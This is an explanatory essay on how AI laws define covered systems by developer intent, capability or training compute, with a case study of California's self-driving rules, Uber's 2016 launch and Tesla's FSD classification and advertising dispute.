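# Defining Covered AI Systems by Developer Intent, Demonstrated Capability or Compute

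## What a legal definition of covered AI has to do

Laws on advanced artificial intelligence impose duties such as publishing a safety plan, reporting accidents or disclosing the results of risk assessments. Few legislators want those duties to apply to simple systems such as spam filters, so each law needs a scope definition, which specifies the systems it applies to (its covered systems). The European Union, California and New York now regulate the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, while the US federal government does not, according to Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*.

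A legal definition of covered AI has to let companies work out whether they must comply and let the enforcement agency work out whom to pursue. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, if such a term is left undefined, cautious firms comply when they need not, others break the law without meaning to, and both sides spend money litigating over scope. Courts can also strike down a vague statute. The US Supreme Court held in 1926 that a law violates due process if people of common intelligence have to guess at its meaning, and EU law has a similar principle of legal certainty.

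*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) sets out six requirements for a legal definition. It should exclude cases that need no regulation, include cases that do, and be precise, understandable, easy to apply with the information at hand, and flexible enough to accommodate technical progress. Existing definitions of "AI" failed the most important of these requirements. A definition based on "achieving goals" includes game-playing programs that pose no threat, but excludes a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, because that car does not achieve its goals. Schuett proposed dropping "AI" as the legal category and instead naming the techniques, applications or capabilities that create a particular risk.

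A definition that covers too much imposes what the Center for Data Innovation calls a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk, while one that covers too little misses dangerous systems the law was meant to regulate. A law can make both errors at once. In comments on a draft California report, the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) warned that a law nobody updates may continue to cover large models that have proved harmless while missing smaller, riskier ones.

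### Intent, capability and inputs

An intent-based definition depends on the purpose a system's maker intends or declares for it. A law might cover any program that its maker sells for ranking job applicants, but not a general text analyser that could do the same work. A capability threshold depends on what the system can do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which an expert working group wrote at the request of Governor Gavin Newsom, gives the example of a model's score on tests of finding software vulnerabilities, since a model good at that could help an attacker. Such standardised sets of tasks or questions are called benchmarks.

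An input threshold is based on what went into making the system, usually training compute. To train a model, a developer runs an enormous number of calculations that adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs improve. Training compute is the total number of those calculations, measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. (FLOPS with a capital S usually means operations per second, a measure of chip speed.) US rules repeatedly use the figure 10^26 FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros. A chip performing 10^15 operations a second would take more than 3,000 years to perform that many, while 20,000 such chips running together without a pause would take about 58 days.

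Thresholds of this sort usually apply to foundation models. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models, defines the term in a typical way. According to the state Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a foundation model is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. Actual definitions mix intent, capability and compute more than the labels suggest. Here, the word "designed" refers to the developer's intent, and the law's definition of a frontier developer also includes intent, since it covers anyone who has begun training a model and "has used, or intends to use" the threshold amount of compute.

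### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Legislators want to prevent harm, which compute measures only indirectly. Compute is a proxy for capability, a measurable stand-in for something harder to measure, because models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. Capability is in turn a proxy for risk, because a more capable model can do more damage when someone misuses it or loses control of it. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* warns that definitions based on stacked proxies are especially likely to stop serving their purpose.

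Training compute can be a poor guide to capability, and capability can be a poor guide to risk. Developers can reach the same performance with fewer operations by using better training methods or distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Two equally capable models can carry very different risks if one has a thousand users and the other a hundred million, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out that training compute does not measure this difference. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that a system trained on certain kinds of data might be dangerous in one field and still score poorly on general benchmarks.

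Using a proxy in regulation can make it less reliable. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. According to the FORRT glossary entry *Goodhart's Law*, Marilyn Strathern gave the law its popular wording in 1997: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The link between compute and capability emerged when developers had no legal reason to keep their compute low. If compute above 10^26 operations triggers expensive duties, some developers will look for ways to gain capability without adding to the compute that is counted.

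Developers game a threshold when they deliberately evade it, but a threshold can also become obsolete without anyone trying to evade it. An engineer who finds a training method that uses less compute, for ordinary commercial reasons, weakens the threshold just as much. A clause against evasion may deal with gaming, but fixing an obsolete threshold requires a new number or a new measure.

A law could define covered AI by risk itself rather than by a proxy, which would let it exclude models that are highly capable but demonstrably safe. But risk is harder to measure than capability, which is already much harder to measure than compute.

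### Tests for comparing definitions

Five questions help in judging any of these definitions.

- Can a developer escape by changing the product, its description or the count, while the risk stays the same?
- Will ordinary technical progress make the definition cover too much or too little?
- Can the developer know before training that the law will apply, or only afterwards?
- Who holds the evidence that settles the matter?
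- Can an outsider check it?

According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, a developer can estimate training compute while drawing up the budget, but learns the test results only once the model exists and the effects on the public only after release. A capability threshold is therefore hard to use for duties that apply early in development. For example, a test score obtained after training comes too late to trigger rules on how developers must handle training data.

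New York City's Local Law 144 shows the problem with letting the regulated party both hold the evidence and decide what it means. The law requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, with public results, but it gives employers wide discretion to judge whether their own tool is in scope. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 posted audits and 13 posted notices to applicants. Outsiders cannot tell whether the remaining employers broke the law, used no such tool, or decided that theirs did not count. In December 2025 the State Comptroller found the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

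Sources disagree about how easily outsiders can check a developer's compute figure. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* treats compute as something regulators can readily measure, monitor and verify, and the companies that run data centres could in principle confirm a developer's figure. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that existing rules rely on numbers that developers report themselves. None of the three jurisdictions it examines, which include the EU and the US, has an independent technical way to check a reported total or discover an undisclosed training run. Test results have the advantage that an outsider with access to the model can run the test again. Intent is probably the hardest to check, because the developer knows it before anyone else does and much of the evidence is in the developer's own plans and emails.

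### Joining tests with "or" and "and"

Many laws combine several tests, and the scope of the definition depends on whether "or" or "and" joins them. If a law covers models that use more than 10^26 FLOP, adding a test for a high benchmark score with "or" widens the definition to models that meet either test, while adding it with "and" narrows the definition to models that meet both. Drafts of SB 1047, a California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, did each of these. One draft added a capability test with "or" to cover efficient future models, and the last draft added a cost floor with "and" to exempt cheap ones.

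The choice between "or" and "and" also affects how easily developers can game the definition. With "or", a developer has to get below both thresholds to escape coverage, while with "and" it can pick whichever is easier to get below. Using "and" also makes enforcement harder, because the agency must prove that a model meets both tests instead of just one. Still, every test added with "or" covers some harmless models of its own, so a legislature that keeps adding them brings back the compliance tax.

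### Definitions that move without amendment

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* also describes a less familiar "epistemic" element, which sorts models by how well regulators understand them. The precedent comes from chemical regulation. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the US Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that are or have been manufactured in the country. Any substance not on the list is "new" and needs clearance. The list is based on familiarity rather than safety, so it can include poisonous substances. An AI law on this pattern would cover models whose abilities nobody yet understood, and would stop covering them as regulators came to understand them.

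The 10^26 FLOP threshold partly followed this logic at first. When US officials and legislators chose it, the most capable models had used 5×10^25 FLOP or less, so any model above the threshold would be beyond existing experience. But there is no instrument for measuring how poorly understood a model is, so a legislature would have to find another proxy or authorise a regulator to classify models by a set procedure.

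Relative definitions also update automatically. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts a general-purpose model or system as frontier AI if its performance across a wide range of benchmarks is at most a year behind the best. The threshold rises as AI improves, provided someone keeps the benchmarks current. But a developer cannot tell from its own records whether its system qualifies, because that depends on what its competitors have achieved.

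### Who can change a definition

Fixed definitions need someone to revise them. Only the legislature can amend a definition in a statute, while an agency can revise one in a rule that it issues under powers the legislature gave it. Agencies tend to have more technical expertise and can revise a rule more easily than a legislature can amend an act, but a statute has more democratic legitimacy and offers fewer grounds for a legal challenge. Many schemes use both, with a broad term in the act and the detail in a rule. The US pesticide statute even defines "pest" to include any organism that the agency's Administrator declares to be one, as Van Arsdale and Frazier note in *Defining "Frontier AI"* (2023).

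Agency rulemaking is still slow. A US agency must normally publish a proposal, take public comments, respond to them, publish the final rule and then wait at least another 30 to 60 days before it takes effect. A White House office also reviews economically significant rules, which typically takes several months. Van Arsdale and Frazier cite agency estimates that range from 6 months to over 4 years, with averages of 1.5 years at the Department of Transportation and 3.5 years at the Food and Drug Administration, though minor changes may go faster. Frontier training compute has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. If that trend continues, it will grow eightfold during an average Transportation rulemaking and 128-fold during an average Food and Drug Administration rulemaking.

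Congress can speed up rulemaking by setting deadlines or by letting an agency issue a rule first and take comments afterwards. An agency can also skip steps for "good cause". One agency relied on that exception for decades to issue weekly volume limits on farm commodities, because it could not predict weather and markets a month ahead. Borrowing an outside technical standard is of limited help, since an agency must specify a fixed version. But Congress can adopt future versions in advance, as it did when it tied the legal meaning of "drug" to the United States Pharmacopoeia.

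Some legislatures keep the power to change the definition themselves. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Under the final law, the state's Department of Technology recommends changes each year, starting by January 1, 2027. Those changes take effect only if the Legislature adopts them, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

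### Loper Bright

US courts can strike down an agency's definition. Under the 1984 Chevron doctrine, a judge who found a statute ambiguous had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency. The Supreme Court overruled Chevron in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide the best reading themselves, giving the agency's view as much weight as its reasoning merits. Congress may still expressly authorize an agency to define a term, in which case a court checks only that the agency stayed within its authority and reasoned properly.

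A dispute over electric motors illustrates the difference. A federal energy law covers "small electric motors" but defines the term loosely. In 2010 the Department of Energy issued a rule that included motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that motors of 1 horsepower or more were too powerful to be "small". The court found the statute ambiguous and the rule reasonable, which was enough for the Department to win under Chevron. The same rule would be more vulnerable to challenge today, because the statute requires the Department to set standards for small motors but never explicitly authorizes it to define them. An agency that set a numerical threshold for "frontier model" without express authority would face the same risk.

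Hickman and Wildermuth (2025), in *Harmonizing Delegation and Deference After Loper Bright*, describe a move from ambiguity to delegation, in which courts look at the words that give an agency its power instead of how unclear the disputed term is. Early results fit that account. Goodwin and Holm (2026), in *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts*, counted 91 lower-court cases from the first 14 months. The agency's interpretation prevailed in 52 of them (57 percent), compared with more than 70 percent in studies of the Chevron years. Agencies won 16 of the 18 cases where the court read the statute as giving them discretion, but only 4 of the 19 where it found the wording unambiguous. These groups are small, and a judge inclined to uphold a rule may also be readier to find discretion in the statute. The figures therefore can't establish that wording alone decides the outcome, but they give drafters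 a good reason to write the delegation into the statute.

It is harder to decide how broad an agency's power to update the definition should be. A power to update a compute threshold may not allow the agency to switch to another measure once compute stops tracking capability, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* advises that policymakers be able to replace the metrics as well as the numbers. But a very broad power is open to challenge under the major questions doctrine, under which courts require clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political significance. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* imagines an agency with a general power to set the "technical conditions" for frontier models. The agency uses a compute threshold for ten years, then adds a capability test to catch a new kind of system that needs little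 compute. A court that favours deregulation might hold that Congress never clearly authorised the agency to add that test.

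## California's self-driving law, Uber and Tesla

California's 2012 law on self-driving cars defines them by what they can do. Developers need a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) before they test such cars on public roads. Uber told the DMV in 2016, and Tesla has told it since 2020, that the law did not cover cars they were promoting to the public as self-driving, because a human still had to watch the road.

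### Capability in the statute, intent in the standard

Section 38750 of the Vehicle Code, in LegiScan's text, defines autonomous technology by its "capability to drive a vehicle" without a human operator's "active physical control or monitoring". A car with this technology built in is an autonomous vehicle. The section excludes cars whose driver aids, such as automated emergency braking, adaptive cruise control or lane keeping, cannot drive the car without a human controlling or monitoring it. Because this exclusion repeats the capability test, it does not settle disputes about whether a car has that capability. Neither the definition nor the exclusion depends on what the developer is trying to build.

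Engineers classify the same systems from Level 0 to Level 5 using J3016, a scale published by the standards body SAE International. At Level 1 the system either steers or controls speed. At Level 2 it does both, but the driver watches the road and remains responsible for the driving. At Level 3 the system does all the driving under certain conditions, and the driver must take over when alerted. A Level 4 system doesn't need a driver to take over, because it brings the car to a safe stop by itself if something fails, though it may work only in certain places or weather. A Level 5 system has no such limits. California's regulations treat only Levels 3 to 5 as autonomous.

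A Level 2 car on sale and a Level 4 prototype under test can look identical to a bystander, because each has a person in the driver's seat watching the road. J3016 distinguishes them by what the maker is building. Law professor William Widen and self-driving safety engineer Philip Koopman quote the rule in *Do Tesla FSD Beta Releases Violate Public Road Testing Regulations?* (JURIST, 2021). Under section 8.2 of the standard's 2021 edition, a feature's level "corresponds to the feature's production design intent", meaning the level its maker intends the finished product to reach, so a prototype that drives badly can still be Level 4. The section adds that it is wrong to class a Level 4 design as Level 2 "simply because on-road testing requires a test driver".

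### Uber in San Francisco

On December 14, 2016, Uber began offering rides in San Francisco in self-driving Volvo SUVs, each with a person in the driver's seat to monitor it and an engineer in the passenger seat. Uber had no testing permit. Levandowski, the head of its self-driving work, argued in *Statement from Anthony Levandowski on Self-Driving in San Francisco* that it didn't need one, because the statute covers cars that can drive without active control or monitoring, and Uber's cars could not. He said they worked in the same way as Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that Bay Area drivers were already using without a DMV permit, so they belonged under the statute's exclusion for driver aids. He added that Uber had asked the DMV what made its technology different and had received no answer.

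Uber had already made the same basic argument at the launch, and the DMV's chief counsel rejected it that day in a letter reprinted in Quartz's *California's DMV says Uber "must cease" operating its self-driving cars* (2016). The counsel quoted Uber's own announcement that the service would let it "continue to improve our technology through real-world operations", and concluded that Uber clearly intended to test autonomous technology. The DMV thus answered an argument about capability with evidence of purpose, without discussing the word "monitoring". The counsel also pointed out that twenty companies, with 130 test vehicles between them, had accepted that the rules applied to them. Those companies had to show that they could pay for damage, and they had to train their test drivers and report every collision and every time the technology had to be switched off for safety.

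Two days later Neri and Tigno (2016), writing for the state Attorney General, threatened to seek an injunction. On December 21 the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 Uber cars. In a press release reprinted in Etopia News' *California DMV revokes Uber's driverless cars' registrations* (2016), the DMV said it did so because the cars had not been properly marked as test vehicles. It added that a developer could get a permit in less than 72 hours after filing a complete application. No judge had to decide what "capability" meant, because the DMV could revoke the registrations itself and Uber then took the cars off the road.

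Uber trucked its self-driving cars to Arizona, which required no special permit for them, according to Fortune's *Uber Wants a Permit to Restart Its Self-Driving Car Pilot in California* (2017). After the move, California could no longer claim to oversee the cars, but they were no safer. Fox Business' *Uber self-driving cars can be tested in California* reports that federal investigators counted 37 crashes involving Uber's test vehicles in the 18 months before a fatal crash in Arizona. In 33 of them, another vehicle had hit the test car.

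Uber gave up its legal position within three months. Fortune (2017) reported that the company received a California permit for two cars on March 8, 2017, and KQED's *Now, Was That So Hard?* adds that the DMV approved 48 people as backup drivers. The cars still needed human monitors, which had been Uber's only reason for refusing to apply in December.

### Smith's argument about unfinished systems

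Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who followed the drafting of the California statute in 2012, recalls in Stanford CIS's *Uber self-driving cars hit the streets of San Francisco* that people discussed Uber's argument at the time. He says they foresaw that a company might one day skip the permit precisely because the law requires human oversight during testing.

In Robohub's *Uber must follow California's laws* (2016), Smith called that argument "textually plausible but contextually untenable". Developers test a self-driving system to develop or demonstrate its ability to drive without supervision, so a system under test does not yet reliably have that ability. The statute's definition describes a vehicle that needs no monitoring, but its testing provisions require a human to monitor the vehicle. If the definition covered only finished systems, the testing rules would have applied to no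 vehicle on the road in 2012 or 2016, and could never apply to a test vehicle. Smith concluded that the Legislature cannot have meant to regulate an empty category, so the rules must apply to "aspirationally automated driving".

This argument shows that the law covers some unfinished systems, but not which ones. Carmakers that sell Level 2 features also collect data from their customers' cars, hoping to automate more of the driving later. Smith accepted that the line was blurry, but he distinguished Uber from Tesla as it was at the time because Uber called its cars self-driving and Tesla did not. He also argued that Uber's cars were on the road to develop the technology, while Tesla's were there mainly to get their occupants somewhere.

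Five years later, in *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"*, Smith (2021) reconciled the argument with the statute's wording. He wrote that a system under development may already have the capability to drive without a human and lack only the capability to do so safely. He compared such a system, with some reservations, to a child who can drive a car but not safely. He also distinguished a system's functional level, which is what the developer assumes it can do now, from its aspirational level, which is what the developer hopes it will eventually do.

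The new reading answers Uber's textual argument, but it makes the definition very broad. A car with adaptive cruise control and lane keeping can also travel some way down an empty motorway with nobody watching, though not safely. If unsafe driving counts as capability, many ordinary driver aids begin to qualify, and the Legislature's exclusion for them covers less. Something other than capability then has to distinguish a prototype from a family car, and Smith proposes the developer's goal.

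The DMV took a similar approach in its regulations. Its 2014 testing rules, which Autoblog (2014) printed, had repeated the statute's phrase about control or monitoring. In the month Uber got its permit, the DMV published a draft that rewrote the definition of "autonomous mode". The version it later adopted covers technology that performs the driving task "with or without a natural person actively supervising" it. A marked-up DMV draft shows that another rule defined an autonomous test vehicle as one that drives itself but needs a test driver or remote operator "to continuously supervise" it. Uber's 2016 argument would have failed under that wording.

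The Legislature did not change its own definition. Draft legislation from 2017, which LegiPlex records, would have defined an autonomous vehicle by how someone operates it or by its level of automation. But the 2024 bill in LegiScan's *CA AB1777* amended other parts of section 38750 and retained the 2012 wording about capability.

### What Tesla told the DMV

By 2020 the differences Smith had seen between Uber and Tesla were disappearing. Tesla was selling Full Self-Driving Capability, or FSD, and had begun a pilot of software that steered, braked and turned on city streets. Tesla called this feature City Streets, and the public knew it as FSD beta. The company's website described a system "designed" to make both short and long journeys while the person behind the wheel did nothing. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, predicted Level 5 by the end of the year.

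Tesla's lawyers gave the DMV a different account. In a December 2020 letter quoted by Carscoops, associate general counsel Eric Williams wrote that "neither Autopilot nor FSD Capability is an autonomous system". Tesla also listed things that City Streets could not handle, including, according to CarBuzz, road debris, emergency vehicles, construction zones, bad weather and unmapped roads. Each item supported the Level 2 classification, because at that level the human has to finish the job of detecting and responding to objects and events.

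Miguel Acosta, the DMV's autonomous vehicles chief, then asked Tesla about its "intended functionality for the final release", as quoted by EV Pulse, and about which of the listed limitations would remain. Intended functionality is decisive under J3016. Tesla answered that it expected the functionality "to remain largely unchanged" in a full release, Electrek reports. According to the letter, as quoted in Zeus News' *Tesla Admits Current 'Full Self-Driving Beta' Will Always Be a Level 2*, City Streets would "continue to be an SAE Level 2, advanced driver-assistance feature", and Tesla would develop "true autonomous features" by an iterative process.

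According to records from the California DMV (2021), officials asked a Tesla engineer, CJ Moore, about Musk's Level 5 prediction in a call on March 9, 2021. Acosta wrote in a memo of the call that "Elon's tweet does not match engineering reality per CJ". Moore said Tesla was at Level 2 and would need to reach one or two million miles per driver interaction before moving to a higher level. Tesla told the officials that Musk was extrapolating from rates of improvement. In April the DMV wrote back to Tesla, noting the company's position that City Streets was Level 2 "notwithstanding other public messaging" and its promise to seek a permit before operating anything at Level 3 or above.

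At the time of the call, the pilot had 824 cars, 71 of them driven by people who did not work for Tesla. Most participants were in California. Yet CarBuzz notes that Tesla had told the state it did no autonomous testing on California roads in 2020, which was correct under Tesla's own classification. In 2022, the DMV was reconsidering whether its autonomous-vehicle rules should apply to FSD. If it had classed the cars as autonomous, Tesla would have had to disclose every crash on public roads, even those under manual control, and the reports would have become public, according to Insurance Journal's *California DMV Reevaluating Approach to Regulating Tesla's Public Self-Driving Test* (2022).

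Tesla has kept to this position as the software has spread. In July 2025 it began a paid ride service in California, with a driver in each car. Tesla (2025) told the state's Public Utilities Commission that it had completed more than 40,000 rides by the end of October, almost all of them using FSD. In the same filing, Tesla argued that a Level 2 system does not make a vehicle autonomous under California law, and noted that Toyota, Ford and many other carmakers sell Level 2 systems that anyone may use without a permit. Uber had made the same comparison in 2016, using Tesla as the example.

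### Widen and Koopman against Tesla

Widen and Koopman argued in 2021 that FSD beta was Level 4, or at least Level 3, and that Tesla was therefore breaking California law. They started from the design-intent rule and compared Tesla's website with each element of the J3016 definition of Level 4. The standard requires sustained driving, and Tesla described short and long trips. It also requires the system to do all the driving and handle failures without expecting a human to step in, and Tesla said the person in the driver's seat would have nothing to do. Tesla also used the word "designed". If Tesla expected its customers to take over after a failure, the feature would drop only to Level 3, which California also regulates.

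On this view, having an attentive driver made no difference, because that driver was a test driver. Tesla called the participants beta testers, selected them, and tracked what went wrong. But according to the California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), testing covers only driving by a manufacturer's "employees, contractors, or designees". Widen and Koopman read the rules to mean that a designee drives the manufacturer's car, while Tesla's customers were driving their own. They concluded that the programme was a deployment rather than lawful testing. Tesla had apparently never sought a deployment permit.

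Smith reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. He agreed with Tesla that FSD was functionally a driver-assistance system, but argued that the testing rules still applied because Tesla was aiming at full automation and using selected customers to get there. He thought those customers could count as test drivers because the statute allows "other persons designated by the manufacturer". His argument fitted the limited beta of 2021 better than it fits a product on general sale. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling* (2026) reports that Tesla now claims 1.1 million FSD subscribers, most of whom are presumably using it for ordinary travel rather than to test it.

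Tesla's best reply is that J3016 assigns a level to each feature. If Tesla meant City Streets to remain a Level 2 feature in its final form, its production design intent was Level 2, and any later self-driving product would be a separate feature with its own level. Widen and Koopman did not fully answer this argument. They objected that Tesla described the final release in its December 2020 letter without stating the level of the current beta, but under section 8.2 the final release determines the level. Their other criticisms are stronger. They pointed out that Tesla discussed only current capabilities in its November 2020 letter, and that a company that keeps a product in beta indefinitely may never issue a final release.

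The separate-feature reply is also hard to reconcile with what Tesla told its customers. The website passage that Widen and Koopman quote goes on to discuss "the future use of these features without supervision", which would depend on reliability and regulatory approval. "These features" were the ones already on sale, and Tesla was promising to update their software until they no longer needed a supervisor. On that description, there is one feature, and it is intended to reach Level 4. J3016 gives a clear answer once someone has decided what the feature is, but different people can describe a product that changes with every update as one long project or as a series of finished products.

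Koopman (2021) argued in *Is Tesla Full Self Driving Level 2, or Level 4?* that if Tesla intended to remove the driver, it was testing a Level 4 system and had to follow the testing rules. If it had no such intention, its advertising might be deceptive.

In 2021, the DMV's regulations cited an edition of J3016 that, as Smith noted, did not contain the sentence about test vehicles. That sentence appeared only in later editions, including the 2021 edition that Widen and Koopman relied on, so the wording that most directly contradicted Tesla's position was not yet part of California's rules.

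### The case over the names

The DMV pursued Tesla on the first half of Koopman's dilemma. It filed complaints over Tesla's advertising in 2022, according to *Tesla Claims DMV Implied Approval of Autopilot and FSD Branding* (Stumpf, 2023), though the DMV's own summary dates the accusations to November 2023. The complaints concerned the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and the statement on Tesla's website about trips with no action by the driver. The DMV argued that cars with these features could not operate as autonomous vehicles when the advertisements appeared or at any time since.

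California had already adopted a rule in 2018 that forbids manufacturers to describe a vehicle as autonomous unless it meets the state's definition of an autonomous vehicle. The Center for Auto Safety (2018) cited the rule in a letter urging the DMV to act on Tesla's Autopilot. A manufacturer that keeps its product below the legal threshold therefore cannot advertise it as autonomous.

Tesla first argued that the DMV had known about the names for years and had done nothing. At a hearing in June 2024, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024), its lawyers also argued that "full self-driving capability" meant the cars would be able to drive themselves in future, after software updates, not that they could do so at the time. This makes some sense as a defence against false advertising, but it is also close to a statement of Level 4 design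 intent. Tesla had assured the same agency that City Streets would remain Level 2.

Administrative Law Judge Juliet Cox let the case proceed and heard it over five days in July 2025. According to WardsAuto, the DMV presented Tesla's website, emails, social media posts and user complaints, and argued that an average consumer takes "self-driving" to mean full autonomy. Cox agreed that both of Tesla's product names were misleading. In the ruling, as quoted by Electrek, Cox placed "Autopilot" in "a long but unlawful tradition" of using ambiguity to mislead consumers and called "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual".

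The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days each. On December 16, 2025, the California DMV adopted the judge's findings but softened the penalty (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would begin. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and in February 2026 the DMV announced that it would not suspend Tesla's licences (*Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026).

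Tesla complied but also sued. In a complaint dated February 13, 2026, it asked the Los Angeles County Superior Court to vacate the order. Tesla said the order "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled it a false advertiser (Konnath, 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*). It argues that the DMV never proved that consumers were confused. Electrek counters that Tesla's own poll, submitted in the DMV case, found that the names at least partly confused about a third of buyers.

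The judge and the DMV decided whether the names misled buyers, but not whether FSD falls under section 38750. No court or other tribunal appears to have ruled on that question, and the other recent decisions on Tesla's self-driving claims did not settle it either. In October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let California buyers sue as a group over Tesla's statement that its cars had all the hardware needed for full self-driving. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that the court did so because the plaintiffs could not show that every buyer had seen the statement, and that it did not rule on the merits. A federal judge also upheld a $243 million verdict over a fatal Autopilot crash, but that decision concerned Tesla's liability for the crash.

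If anything, the case over the names helps Tesla on classification. The DMV has now formally found that the cars cannot operate as autonomous vehicles, so it would be awkward for the DMV to classify them as such under a definition that depends on capability alone.

### The DMV's newest definition

California's newest regulations make that position easier to hold, because they no longer define an autonomous vehicle by capability alone. The latest text of the California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines it as one that is "capable or designed with the goal of operating" at Level 3, 4 or 5. A car that cannot yet operate at those levels is therefore covered if it was designed with that goal. Having a person monitor the car and take over when something fails does not affect whether it counts as an autonomous test vehicle. The regulations also cite the April 2021 edition of J3016, which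 contains the sentence on test vehicles that the DMV's rules lacked when Widen and Koopman were writing.

The regulations also say that the DMV may use "any relevant information available" when classifying a car, including demonstrations by the manufacturer, reports from other agencies and media sources. The company's own statement of the car's automation level is only one piece of evidence. Medical-device regulators can similarly consider objective evidence of a device's intended use beyond what its label says.

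Even under the new wording, a manufacturer could argue that capability remains a separate requirement, because the same paragraph first describes an autonomous vehicle as one that "is capable of operating without the active physical control or monitoring" of a person. It could also argue that the DMV has gone beyond the statute, which mentions only capability. The DMV's natural reply would be Smith's argument that a law on testing has to cover systems that do not work yet. Tesla could also still make its separate-feature reply, since someone has to decide which product the "goal" belongs to.

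### Evidence against a declared intent

Companies have reasons to tell customers and investors one thing and regulators another, so their public statements are often the best evidence against them. The DMV used Uber's launch announcement as evidence, and Widen and Koopman used Tesla's website. But promotional statements may be exaggerated. Moore's comment that Musk's prediction did not match engineering reality suggests that a regulator who took Musk literally would have overestimated the software. The comment is weaker evidence about Tesla's goal, because an engineer can think a deadline is unrealistic and still be working towards the same product.

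A company's conduct is harder to exaggerate than its claims. Tesla told the DMV that it recorded each time the feature failed or a driver switched it off, then labelled the video and used it to improve the software. It also had in mind a figure of one or two million miles per driver interaction for moving to a higher level. A company that measures its progress towards driving without a human probably intends to get there, though this doesn't prove that it intends the current feature to do so. Some of Tesla's conduct is consistent with both a Level 2 product and a Level 4 prototype. According to its 2025 filing, FSD switches itself off if the driver stops paying attention, and the driver cannot turn it back on for the rest of the trip. Either kind of system should have such a safeguard when an ordinary customer is using it.

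Tesla corrected a misleading advertisement by adding "(Supervised)" to FSD's name, which required no change to the software but removed evidence that the company was aiming for a higher level of automation. Electrek reports that in February 2026 Tesla also stopped selling FSD for a one-time price of $8,000 and offered it only by subscription, which separated the product from the old promise that buyers would eventually get unsupervised driving. Under a rule that depends on intent, a company can make changes like these for good consumer-protection reasons and still weaken the case for covering it. The older statements remain on record, but a regulator has to show that they still describe the company's plans.

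When a regulator has broad power to weigh evidence, the outcome also depends heavily on the regulator's attitude. California decided that a Tesla feature that lets owners summon their parked cars was not "driverless". Commenting on the decision in Stanford CIS's *Now your Tesla can come pick you up*, Smith said that an unreceptive regulator can always find "language they could use to shut this down", while a receptive one would allow companies plenty of flexibility, at least until there was a crash.

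Outsiders have had trouble seeing the DMV's evidence. Acosta's memo became public because Aaron Greenspan of the legal-records site PlainSite requested it under the state's public records law. The DMV blacked out part of the memo and withheld some related emails, saying that releasing its internal deliberations would discourage candid discussion among staff.

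## Intended purpose in medical-device law and the EU AI Act

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product is a medical device if the people who sell it intend it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, or for affecting the structure or function of the body. Unless an exemption applies, they need clearance or approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they sell it. Whether the FDA can regulate a material can depend on its purpose. In the Federal Register (2021), the agency gives the example of silicone, which is within its jurisdiction when a clinic operator injects it to enlarge a customer's buttocks but not when a factory uses it.

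### Evidence of intended use

The FDA issued its first rule on determining intended use in 1952 and last amended it in 2021. The version now in force for devices is the Code of Federal Regulations' *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), or 21 CFR 801.4. It defines intended use as the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the product's labelling. The FDA infers this intent from evidence instead of relying on the company's own account. The evidence can come from labels, advertisements and spoken statements, the product's design or composition, or the circumstances in which the company distributes it.

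Some commenters on the 2021 amendment argued that only promotional claims should count. The FDA replied that a manufacturer could then escape regulation by making no claims, or by making false ones such as "not for human use". It cited a 1992 case about surgeons' gloves stored in a rodent-infested facility. The manufacturer denied that it intended the gloves for medical procedures, but the court found "overwhelming evidence" that it did, because the only customer bought them solely for medical use and the cornstarch on site was a type used only with medical gloves. In a later case, a website sold the active ingredients of prescription drugs "for research only", and a jury convicted the seller on every count.

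A product's design can also be evidence of an intended use different from the one on its label. The FDA's examples include a stent sized for a use other than the one its maker declares. Commenters objected that counting design as evidence would discourage products with several uses. The FDA replied that design had long counted as evidence without having that effect. For software, it said that it may leave a function the maker has locked out of its review, but that the maker must get any necessary permission before unlocking it. A lock is easier to check than a promise about how customers will use a product.

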